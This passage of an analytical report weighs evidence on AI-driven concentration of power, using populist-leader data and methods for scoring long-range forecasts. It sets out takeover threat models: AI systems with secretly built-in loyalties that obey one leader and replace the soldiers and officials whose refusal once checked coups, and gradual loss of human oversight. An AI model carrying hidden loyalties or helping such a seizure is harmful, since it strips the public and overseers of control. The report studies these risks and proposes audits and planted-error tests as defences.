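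Persuasion and skill are easier to study than shared knowledge because researchers can still create a comparison group by lottery. They could pay randomly chosen students or doctors to work without AI on fixed days and test everyone once a year. But researchers cannot keep people from AI for a decade, and withholding a tool that finds cancers doctors miss would be unethical. In these cases, records from before adoption are the only baseline, and a hospital that has not yet introduced the tool can still collect them.

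## Evidence on concentration of power

Predictions that AI will concentrate power are unusually hard to judge, because whoever gains the power may also gain control of the courts, newspapers and statistics that others would use to check the predictions. How early the signs would appear therefore matters, and two well-known accounts differ on this.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of human influence that could happen without anyone intending it. It argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because they depend on human labour and thought. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI takes over this work, people lose their bargaining power as well as their wages. As David Duvenaud, a co-author, told Rob Wiblin in August 2025, "life can only get so bad when you're needed".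 The paper distinguishes a relative loss, in which people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, from an absolute loss, which leaves them worse off than before.

*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing the use of AI, compares this future with rentier states, which get most of their income from oil and so have less reason to please their citizens. The comparison is useful, but the paper wrongly says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia has spent heavily on public jobs and services while giving its citizens little say in government, a relative loss that income figures alone would not show.

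In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how AI could let someone seize power suddenly. A coup today needs soldiers who obey and officials who keep working, and it can fail if they refuse. AI systems that could replace them would remove this check. The danger is greatest if those systems answer to one leader, if their makers have secretly built loyalties into them, or if a small group has sole access to the most capable ones.

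The contrast resembles Kasirzadeh's between accumulative and decisive risks, although people could lose power by either route without dying out.

### What each account predicts

Neither account gives a start date, so the table counts from the year employers and governments begin replacing staff with AI on a large scale. The employment studies suggest this had not happened by mid-2026. The entries are inferences from the two arguments.

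| | Gradual disempowerment | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| After 2 years | Cheaper services, better-briefed politicians, a slight fall in labour's share of income | Probably nothing in public, though auditors might find systems that obey one person |
| After 5 years | Tax revenue shifts from wages to AI profits, strikes achieve less, and governments limit protest | Either the same quiet or a seizure with a known date |
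| After 15 years | Elections still take place but seldom change policy, and promises to restore human control fail | After a seizure, no peaceful change of leader; otherwise, perhaps still quiet |
| What would count against it | AI does much of the work, yet voters still win higher benefits and remove governments | Many countries have such AI for many years and nobody attempts a coup, or people defeat the attempts |

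Duvenaud expects most goods and services to become cheaper in the early years and thinks there may be a long period when "things are kind of OK". In the gradual account, the frightening phase comes later, once the machine economy has grown enough to compete with people for land or energy. A contented public in year two would therefore not be evidence against the prediction.

Duvenaud estimates a 70 to 80 percent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, from all causes. Suppose an observer spreads a 75 percent chance evenly over the 75 years from 2025, and starts out giving equal credence to this forecast and to the view that the destruction will never happen. After fifteen years without it, the observer's belief in the forecast falls only from 50 to 46 percent. It falls even less if the observer puts more of the probability in later years, when Duvenaud expects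 the danger to come.

Years without an AI-enabled coup are also weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of one in a country were 1 percent a year, there would be an 86 percent chance of seeing none in fifteen years. It would take about 300 country-years without one to reject a rate that high at the usual 5 percent level. Twenty countries could supply those in fifteen years, but only if all of them had AI capable of supporting a coup and their risks were independent.

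### Is the gradual account too vague to test?

Davidson also criticises the gradual account in rough notes called *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He finds it too abstract to assess, and asks for examples of strong incentives to do things that harm people, such as no longer growing food. He points out that when AI does all the work, the income goes to the people who own the AI. Most citizens might lose influence, but the result would be extreme inequality among humans rather than all humans losing power. He guesses that a world where everyone loses power, even though AI systems do what their makers want, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong aims.

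Proponents of the gradual account reply that people can own something without controlling it. Officials in Britain have collected customs in the king's name since about the thirteenth century. The king once decided what to collect and how to spend the money, but now decides neither. Owners also depend on a state to enforce their property rights. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but they could not recover that way if nobody needed human labour.

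Critics answer that observers could have followed the English kings' loss of power through plenty of dated events. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. Even so, anyone who declared in 1649 that the monarchy had lost its power for good would have been premature, because Charles II took the throne in 1660.

The example of the king shows that a nominal owner can lose control, but not how likely this is. Researchers could test whether it has happened by checking if shareholders, ministers and others with formal authority can still make an organisation do something it would not otherwise do. If they can, Davidson's version is the better description, even if everyone else has lost influence.

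Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. Kulveit and Kasirzadeh describe societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas in history people have organised, resisted and changed course. The criticism is fair, and observers could also record whether resistance slows the spread of AI. But Jedlička's alternative, in which the future may branch, reverse or jump, is compatible with almost any data, so it is harder to refute than the gradual scenarios.

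Predictions of permanent disempowerment raise a separate problem, because observation can refute a claim of permanence but cannot prove it. The same is true of a claim that a harm will never come. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that permanent disempowerment requires both a loss of meaningful influence and the lasting absence of any realistic way to restore it. Observers could in principle measure influence, and the paper scores it from 0 to 1, but it acknowledges that any score depends on value judgements about which forms of influence matter. A score of 0.5 could also mean either that everyone has kept half of their influence or that half the people have kept all of it.

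### What happened under populist leaders

Economists have measured the kind of harm that the gradual account describes. *Populist Leaders and the Economy* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2023) examines what happened to countries after a populist took office. It defines a populist as a leader who sets "the people" against "the elites" and claims to be the only true representative of the people. The researchers searched 770 academic works for descriptions of 1,482 leaders in 60 countries between 1900 and 2020, and classified 51 as populists.

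Their main estimates use the 28 periods of populist rule that began between 1946 and 2004, for which they had fifteen years of data before and after each one began. For each period, they combined countries without populist leaders into a synthetic control that matched the country's GDP over the previous fifteen years. They then averaged the gaps between each country's GDP and that of its synthetic control.

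For the first two years after a populist took office, GDP per person was almost the same as in the synthetic controls. A gap became visible after two to three years and then widened, and after fifteen years GDP per person was more than 10 percent below the controls. A second method, which compared populists with other new leaders who took office in similar conditions, also found that populists did no worse for the first three years.

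Anyone judging these leaders in year two or three would therefore have found no harm, just when many of them were facing their first re-election campaign. Some would have looked successful, such as Alan García in Peru, Rafael Correa in Ecuador and the Kirchners in Argentina, who all had better growth at first and much weaker growth later.

The averages also show how much data a fair verdict needs. In the simplest comparison, annual growth was 0.97 percentage points lower than normal in the five years after a populist came to power, with a standard error of 0.41. Over fifteen years it was 1.04 points lower, with a standard error of 0.22. By the 2.8 rule, the smallest gap the comparison could reliably detect is about 1.15 points a year over five years and about 0.6 over fifteen. If the true gap is close to 1 point, a five-year study would miss it about a third of the time, even with decades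 of cases from many countries, which is far more data than someone judging a single leader has.

#### Power moved before income

GDP does not measure concentration of power, since a country could become richer while its government escaped all control. Funke and colleagues therefore also tracked three indices of judicial independence, election fairness and press freedom from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a database of expert ratings. The indices began to fall behind those of the synthetic controls shortly after populists took office and kept falling behind for more than a decade. After ten years the gap was 5 to 15 index points, roughly the difference between Norway and Colombia.

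Changes in the courts would have given grounds for concern earlier than changes in the economy. Labour's share of income was not an early sign, since it hardly changed for about ten years. A stable labour share is therefore weak evidence that political power has not shifted.

After the early decline in the indices, only 8 of the 51 leaders became full autocrats. Most kept holding elections, though often under unfair conditions.

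#### The limits of the comparison

Countries tend to choose populist leaders after things have gone wrong. Funke and colleagues found that a banking crisis raised the probability of a populist taking office by more than 40 percentage points. Their synthetic controls had similar histories, with a 38 percent chance of a banking crisis in the preceding five years, the same as the populist countries, compared with 20 percent among all potential donors. When the researchers moved each populist's arrival five years earlier, no gap between the populist countries and their controls appeared until the real date. When they assigned imaginary populists to other countries, the average gap was a quarter to a third as large.

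These checks make it unlikely that the results simply reflect earlier bad luck. They cannot rule out a cause that arrived at the same time as the leader, such as a collapse of trust between social groups that got the leader elected and damaged the economy.

Researchers cannot repeat this design for AI because AI has no clear start date and few countries are unaffected. They can still use the finding that different measures change at different speeds, and they can track several measures for at least ten years.

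### Which indicators exist for AI

Concentration of power through AI would show up in several kinds of records. Some began decades before generative AI, so researchers can compare current values with past ones, but others have hardly any history.

| Indicator | Baseline from before generative AI | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power held by the largest owners | Weak: supercomputer rankings go back to 1993 but omit most private AI data centres | Owners may rent their machines to rivals |
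| Share of AI revenue earned by the largest companies | None for AI itself; company accounts for the older parts of the business | A falling share of a fast-growing market |
| Lobbying and campaign money | Good in the United States, where the law has long required disclosure | Technology companies also lobby about tax, trade and competition |
| Labour's share of income | Good: data for many countries start in 1950 | Trade, recessions and changes in self-employment |
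| Government dependence on a few suppliers | Partial: contract records | Secret contracts, and AI bought through resellers |
| Democracy indices | Good: more than a century of ratings | Experts may become gloomier for reasons unrelated to the country |

An AI company can lose market share while its power grows. Suppose the largest AI company has 80 percent of an industry that makes up 1 percent of the economy, and later has 30 percent of one that makes up 20 percent. Its market share has fallen, but its share of the whole economy has risen from 0.8 to 6 percent. Judging whether power has become more concentrated therefore requires both figures.

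To measure how much AI companies spent to influence legislators, researchers would have to add up donations and lobbying fees from the companies, their executives and the groups they fund. Spending on AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms shows only how campaigns used AI.

Labour's share of income is the indicator closest to the argument that AI will cause harm gradually. In the United States it has long been around 60 percent, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest extending such measures to show AI's share of output separately. But confirming a decline would take years. If the share falls by half a point a year and typically strays 1 point from its trend, the wait is about 8 years by Weatherhead's formula, adapted for yearly data by replacing the multiplier of 3.3 with 11.4. With a correlation of 0.5 between one year's deviation and the next, the wait is nearly 12 years. Detecting a decline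 would not establish that AI had caused it.

#### Measuring dependence directly

None of these series shows whether officials still make their own decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces could gradually give up authority without anyone noticing until it is gone. It calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, after which researchers could look for it by tracking the same systems over time.

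If the share of AI recommendations that officials overrule fell from 20 percent to 2, the AI might have improved or the officials might have stopped checking. Governments could distinguish the two by planting errors among the recommendations and recording how many the officials catch. If officials catch 90 percent at the start, 100 planted errors a year would be enough to reliably detect a fall to about 75 percent. Agencies could also spend a week each year without their main AI supplier and publish what stopped working. Both tests need a baseline from before staff come to rely on AI.

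### When the verdict may come too late

Davidson argues that people can leave gradual disempowerment until later, because they will understand it better as it unfolds and will have strong reasons to stop it. With a coup, the plotters may already be too strong to stop by the time it is obvious. *Position* disagrees about waiting on the gradual route, and urges governments to pass AI taxes now, before they lose the incentive to look after citizens whose taxes no longer fund the state.

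Both sides make an assumption about whether the evaluation horizon comes before or after the point when people can no longer reverse the harm. Waiting is reasonable if the harm becomes visible well before that point, but it achieves nothing if the harm becomes visible only afterward.

Nobody has measured when the point of no return would come. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models the date by assuming that institutions which rely on AI lose 8 percent of their human capacity a year, and also tests rates from 3 to 15 percent. If the point of no return came when half the capacity had gone, it would arrive after about 8 years at 8 percent, 23 years at 3 percent and 4 years at 15 percent. Confirming a fall in labour's share would take 8 to 12 years, which would be soon enough only at rates towards the lower end of the range.

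The 8 percent figure is more a judgement than a measurement. The studies behind it cover topics such as outsourcing and individual skills, and one reports losses of 10 to 15 percent a month. Losing 10 percent a month would leave less than a third of a skill after one year. Whole institutions may decline much more slowly, because they can retrain people and hire new ones.

The record of populist leaders offers evidence both for and against the irreversibility argument. Of 72 periods in office, 58 had ended by December 2020, so most leaders who weakened their institutions eventually left. But only 20 ended through an election or a term limit. The rest ended in resignations, impeachments, military takeovers and deaths. Supporters of the argument would add that these exits depended on the cooperation of soldiers, judges and crowds, so the record would be a poor guide if AI replaced them.

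#### Who announces the verdict

People who gain power also have reasons to say that nothing has happened. In the populist cases, press freedom and the courts both weakened, so the damage extended to the institutions that would normally report it. A government can redefine a statistic, stop publishing it or dismiss the official in charge. Companies have a similar but weaker influence over the evidence, because many measures of AI use come from their own records. For example, the exposure scores that Korinek and colleagues used came from Anthropic.

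Outside raters such as V-Dem's experts reduce the problem, and keeping copies of the raw data in several countries would also help. The opposite error, a false alarm, is also possible. A party that has lost an election has a strong incentive to call the winner's ordinary policies a seizure of power, and if it does so after every defeat, people may ignore a later warning that is true.

### The cost of acting without proof

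If nobody can prove the harm in time, governments have to decide based on probabilities, and how likely the harm must be to justify a precaution depends on the precaution's price. As a rough calculation, suppose the harm would cost 10 percent of GDP a year for 30 years. The populist study found a loss of about that size after fifteen years. Ignoring growth and interest, the total would be three years' worth of GDP. Audits for hidden loyalties, planted-error tests and a trained human reserve might cost 0.1 percent of GDP a year, or 3 percent of one year's GDP over the same period. If they always prevented the harm, they would be worth buying as long as the harm had at least a 1 percent chance of happening. If they worked one time in ten, the harm would need to have at least a 10 percent chance.

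A ban on replacing workers with AI is much harder to justify. If it cut growth by half a percentage point a year for fifteen years, GDP would end up 7.5 percent lower, and the total loss over 30 years would be about 1.7 years' worth of GDP. Even if the ban always worked, the harm would need to be about 58 percent likely to justify it. If the ban worked only half the time, it would not be justified even if the harm were otherwise certain. These estimates leave out the value of political freedom, which would strengthen the case for acting, and any lives that faster medical progress would save, which would weaken it.

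Some precautions could bring about the outcome they are meant to prevent. A government that fears misuse might license only two or three companies to build powerful AI, and then depend on them. One that fears a coup might put all advanced AI under a single agency, which would give the next plotter a single target to seize. Davidson adds that refusing to hand decisions to reliable AI could be a grave mistake, because human officials are often selfish or incompetent. Laws that expire after five years unless legislators renew them would limit the damage from a mistaken precaution, as long as the legislature can still let them lapse.

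## Forecasting records: scoring people before the answer is in

A government that has to act before there is proof needs a probability, and for most AI harms that probability can only come from someone's judgement. The natural way to choose whose judgement to trust is to look at who has been right before. That is difficult with long-range forecasts because most of the outcomes are still years away. Statisticians have found fair ways to score a forecast before its outcome is known, and psychologists have found a way to reward careful forecasts that nobody may live to check.

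### The Brier score

Most forecasting tournaments use a score named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. A forecaster gives an event the probability f, and the penalty is

(f − x)²

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who gave 90 percent to an event that happened has a penalty of 0.01. If the event did not happen, the penalty is 0.81. Someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25 whatever happens.

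The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 70 percent likely. Forecasting 70 percent gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, compared with 0.30 for claiming certainty and 0.25 for saying 50 percent. If the penalty were the unsquared gap between the forecast and the outcome, the honest forecast would have an expected penalty of 0.42 and claiming certainty only 0.30, so forecasters would learn to exaggerate.

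We can learn very little from a single score, since an event with a 10 percent chance happens one time in ten. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true odds and another is always 10 percentage points too high. On questions with roughly even odds, the second forecaster's penalty is 0.01 larger on average, but chance moves the difference on any one question by about 0.10. By the 2.8 rule, telling the two apart reliably takes about 780 independent questions. If the second forecaster is 20 points too high, it takes about 200. People who predict AI's effects on society have far fewer settled questions than that on their records.

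### Scoring a forecast of when something will happen

For a forecast of timing, the forecaster states F(s), the probability that the event will have happened by time s. This is one minus the survival function that measures how expected a quiet year was. Judges can score it with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (H(s) − F(s))² ds

Here H(s) is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The formula takes the Brier penalty at each moment on the forecaster's probability that the event has already happened, then adds up these penalties over time, so the result is in units of time. If the event happens in year four, a forecaster who spread the probability evenly over ten years gets a penalty of 0.93 years. One who named year six with certainty gets a penalty of two years, the size of the miss.

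A forecast is censored when somebody scores it before the event has happened. The judge doesn't know H beyond the scoring date, so they cannot finish the sum. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) tested several ways round this in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*. They simulated 10,000 products that fail after six months on average, and invented forecasters whose skill they knew in advance. One forecaster has the correct odds for each product, and another has the same information but expects failures too soon. The table shows their penalties in months, and the correct forecaster should have the lower one in every row.

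| Scoring method | Correct forecaster | Forecaster who expects failure too soon |
|---|---|---|
| Full CRPS, after every product has failed | 0.495 | 0.576 |
| CRPS after four months, counting only products that have failed | 0.315 | 0.237 |
| Survival-CRPS, cut off at two months | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS, cut off at six months | 0.232 | 0.275 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS, cut off at twelve months | 0.479 | 0.558 |

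After four months, the products that have failed are the 21 percent that failed early, so counting only those makes someone who always says "soon" look good. Anyone who judges AI forecasters by the harms that have already arrived makes the same mistake.

Survival-CRPS has a subtler fault. *Countdown Regression* (Avati, Duan and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for predicting patients' deaths from medical records and presented it as proper, but Rindt and colleagues later showed that it is not. It scores the whole forecast if the event has happened, but only the part up to the cut-off if it has not.

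For example, suppose an event will come in either year 2 or year 20, with equal chances, and the judge scores the forecast in year 10. If the event comes in year 2, the score penalizes the forecaster for doubting it over the 18 years up to year 20. If it has not come by year 10, the score penalizes the forecaster for having expected it over only eight years. A forecaster who believes the odds are even has an expected penalty of 3.25 years for saying so, and can cut it to 2.77 by claiming to be 69 percent sure of year 2.

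The threshold-weighted CRPS removes the temptation by stopping the sum at the cut-off in both cases. Each mistake then carries a penalty of eight years, and forecasters again expect their best score when they report what they believe. The score is proper for forecasts about the period up to the cut-off and is unaffected by forecasts about later years. A logarithmic version has the same property.

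The forecaster in the earlier example is certain that a harm will arrive between one and five years from now, with all dates equally likely. If nothing has happened, this forecaster's threshold-weighted penalty is about one day after 18 months, two months after three years, and 16 months after five. A rival who said "never" has no penalty as long as nothing happens, so a judge who ranked the two at 18 months would put the rival ahead by about a day. But if the harm arrives at the four-year mark, the rival's penalty at five years is one year and the forecaster's is seven months.

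Even proper scores can rank forecasters differently depending on the cut-off. Taggart and colleagues' simulation also included a forecaster with good information who expected failures too late, and a less informed one with no bias. At six months the late-expecting forecaster was ahead, with a score of 0.380 against 0.440. At twelve months the less informed one was ahead, with 0.920 against 0.943. Both rankings are right, because the first forecaster was the better guide to the early months. Similarly, someone who underrates a slow harm from AI could have the better record for years and still be a worse guide to the 2030s.

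Taggart and colleagues also proved that no rule of this kind can fairly score a forecast of the average date, because an average depends on how late the latest possible dates are. Judges can fairly score a median date, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. But if nobody has seen the event by 2040, forecasters who gave medians of 2050 and 2080 will both have penalties of zero.

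The cut-off may also differ from case to case. An economist who follows workers until AI takes their jobs will lose track of some after one year and others after six. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, handle this by weighting each later moment by the chance that the worker would still have been under observation. They estimate those chances separately from the forecasts, because deriving the weights from the forecast being scored can reverse the rankings. Their method assumes that, after accounting for what else is known about the workers, losing track of them is unrelated to AI taking their jobs. That assumption fails if the firms that replace staff with AI are also the ones that stop sharing their payroll data.

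### Reciprocal scoring

Some questions will be answered too late to reward anyone, and others will never be answered. For example, nobody will observe what the unemployment rate would have been in 2030 without AI. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed paying forecasters to predict each other's forecasts. The organiser divides people with strong records into two separate groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. People whose predictions are closer to that median win larger prizes.

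The idea is that people who expect the others to do careful work can best match them by doing careful work too. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Answering zero takes no effort, 100 million takes a quick web search, and 500 million takes serious modelling. If they win a prize only when all three agree, they could settle on any of the three answers. If everyone knows that one of them always does the modelling, the other two can win only by answering 500 million.

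They list four ways it can go wrong. Forecasters may copy a bias they think the others have, leave out information the others have not seen, be lazy, or collude with friends in other groups. They address the problem of private information by using large groups. If each of 50 people in the other group has a 10 percent chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5 percent. That works for a fact in an obscure newspaper article, but it is less convincing for an engineer's knowledge of an unreleased AI system, which nobody in the other group can find.

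Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 online participants in June 2021, with ten questions about matters such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases at the end of that month. They randomly assigned participants to three groups, which were promised prizes for a good Brier score, for a good reciprocal score, or by lottery. The median errors, on a scale where lower is better, were −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the Brier group did slightly better than the reciprocal group (−0.61 against −0.51).

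The experiment shows that the prize makes people try harder. It is weaker evidence that the method finds the truth about distant events. The answers were known in less than four weeks, and the reciprocal group had to predict the forecasts of superforecasters, who have outstanding records on short-range questions. Nobody has such a record for the year 2100, so a whole panel could agree closely and still be wrong.

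### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, used reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts estimated the chances of various disasters, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The tournament used ordinary accuracy prizes for questions up to 2030 and reciprocal scoring for later ones. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, gives the median forecasts about AI:

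| Forecast (percent) | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10 percent of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01 | 0.73 | 2.13 |
| | AI experts | 0.35 | 5 | 12 |
| AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | Superforecasters | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| | AI experts | 0.02 | 1.1 | 3 |

The extinction figures come from 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts. After months of argument, the two groups' median estimates for 2100 still differed by a factor of nearly eight.

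The two groups disagreed about more than how soon powerful AI would come. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can stand in for human labour, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the experts' rose from 2 percent to 6 percent. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

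People with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates. In the top fifth, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.088 percent among superforecasters and 0.24 percent among experts. If reciprocal scores measure good judgement about the far future, this favours the lower estimates. But the top fifth includes only five experts. The superforecasters also scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups predicted the experts about equally well. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small community who often discuss forecasts together.

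Waiting until 2100 would not settle the matter either, because nobody could score the forecasts if humanity had died out, and survival would barely distinguish them. If humanity survives, the Brier penalty is 0.00001 for a forecast of 0.38 percent and 0.0009 for one of 3 percent. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally should then raise their trust in the superforecasters only from 50 to 50.7 percent.

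#### The near-term questions

The only way to learn anything sooner is to look at the questions that have closed. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to the outcomes that occurred.

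| Outcome | Superforecasters (percent) | Experts (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2 | 25 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Average | 9.7 | 24.6 |

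These four events are hardly independent, since they all reflect the same surprise, which was how fast language models improved. Counted as one event, they favour the experts by about 3 to 1. Treating them as independent and multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1. The result is a good reason to trust the experts more on how fast AI improves, but a much weaker reason to trust them on extinction, because fast progress could lead to either a safe or a disastrous outcome.

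The experts were not better in general either. They expected direct air capture to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual, but it did not beat the trend rule.

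The institute had hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose long-range views to trust, but the correlations between people's accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. With at most 169 people, the study could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.2 or more, so it rules out a strong link but not a weak one. Thirty-eight questions are also too few to measure one person's skill well, which would make any link look weaker than it is. The next large group of questions closes in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1 percent and the experts at 9 percent.

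### Forecasts that waited 25 years

Hardly anyone has collected probability forecasts with set dates and then waited 25 years to check them. Philip Tetlock did so as a sideline to his study of experts' political forecasts. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

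These are the Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts, next to those for two simple rules. The second rule has an unfair advantage because it uses the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known at the start.

| Topic | Cases that changed (percent) | Experts | Non-experts | Always say "no change" | Always give the true frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 12 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
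| Borders | 23 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

On nuclear weapons, specialists gave an average probability of 72 percent to the changes that happened within 25 years and 9 percent to those that did not. On borders, specialists were no better than other well-educated people. Errors grew the further ahead the forecast, about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons. A forecaster's early accuracy on a topic may therefore be some guide to later accuracy on the same topic. The 2022 tournament's finding of no link does not contradict Tetlock's, because it concerned whether accuracy on a mixture of topics goes with a particular opinion about the end of the century.

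Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their study. They chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance. The five nuclear changes in the data come from only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, and they had asked about two of those countries in both years. Forecasters had to answer in steps of 10 percent, and 65 percent of all answers were zero.

Tetlock and colleagues also warn against reputations that rest on a disaster not happening. In 1997, the nuclear specialists gave nuclear war within ten years a 5 percent chance on average, and the others gave it 13 percent. No war came, so the specialists have the better record. If war had come before 2007, the specialists' average penalty would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for catastrophes because its penalty grows without limit as the probability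 given to an event that happens approaches zero.

Researchers have also tested whether people correctly add up risk over time. A 1 percent risk each year comes to a 63 percent risk over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Forecasters raised their estimates for longer periods, but usually by too little. Someone who gives AI a small chance of causing serious harm "this year" and a similar chance "this century" has probably made the same mistake.

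### The 2026 panel on AI timelines

The institute now runs a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public every month. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the April and May round. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

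The median expert gave only an 80 percent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it did, the chance was 25 percent by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. The overall chance therefore reaches 50 percent when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 percent, around 2057. Headlines such as "experts expect AGI by 2050" omit the condition and give a date about seven years too early.

The question will count as settled when more than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists. This avoids a dispute over who decides, but it means that people are forecasting their colleagues' opinions, as in reciprocal scoring. Such questions are easy to misread, and the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP* after the blogger titotal explained an error in how it had presented one of them. A forecaster who expects 30 percent of the panel to pick a scenario is not giving that scenario a 30 percent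 chance, since it would lose the vote with only 30 percent support.

The panel's shorter-term forecasts may have been settled too quickly to be useful. In April it estimated the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The median was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panellists had expected this progress to take more than eight months, but most of it happened within three weeks.

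In 2022, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did, but by 2026 their median dates for AGI and for reliable eight-hour software tasks were slightly earlier than the experts'. Someone who had chosen the superforecasters in 2022 as the cautious side would have to decide whether to stay with them or with the view that progress will be slower.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Most public predictions come without probabilities, and often without a margin of error. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* cites a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. It had about 6.1 billion. The forecast was off by 4 percent, but nobody had stated how large an error would still count as right. Two well-known predictions about AI are vaguer, but the periods they covered have ended, so people can at least judge them on the evidence.

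In November 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning would do better than radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He said it might take ten years, and that "people should stop training radiologists now". The five years ended in November 2021 and the ten in November 2026.

Hinton's claim about capability was partly right. In January 2020, researchers at Google reported in *Nature* that their system had beaten all six radiologists in a test of reading mammograms, which is one of the many tasks in a radiologist's job. In a later Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, AI support let radiologists find 29 percent more cancers while reading 44 percent fewer scans. The trial shows that AI helps radiologists, but it didn't test whether AI could work alone.

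General-purpose models were still far behind specialists on the full range of scans in September 2025. In a test called *Radiology's Last Exam*, specialists correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 50 difficult cases, and the best model 30 percent. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that result does not show how they compared when the ten years ran out. The five-year version of the prediction was false for radiology as a whole but true for some tasks. Judging the ten-year version requires a new test with current systems.

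The prediction about jobs clearly failed. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025, and that radiologists' average pay was 48 percent higher than in 2015. The *New York Times* found that the Mayo Clinic had 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. One reason it failed is that radiologists spent only about a third of their time reading scans, according to a study Mousa cites. Another is that hospitals order more scans when reading them becomes quicker. If medical schools had followed Hinton's advice, the shortage of radiologists would be worse.

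Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that the remark had been too broad, that it referred only to image analysis, and that it was wrong on timing but not on direction. This is the "off on timing" defence again, which a score for timing can test. Suppose the remark meant an 80 percent chance by year five, rising to 99 percent by year ten, and that AI overtook radiologists in year eight. The threshold-weighted penalty over the ten years would be 3.3 years. A sceptic who had given only a 10 percent chance by year ten, rising evenly, would have a penalty of 1.7 years. Even if Hinton had been right about the decade, the confidence about the first five years would have led to a larger penalty than the sceptic's doubt.

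### Amodei and the code

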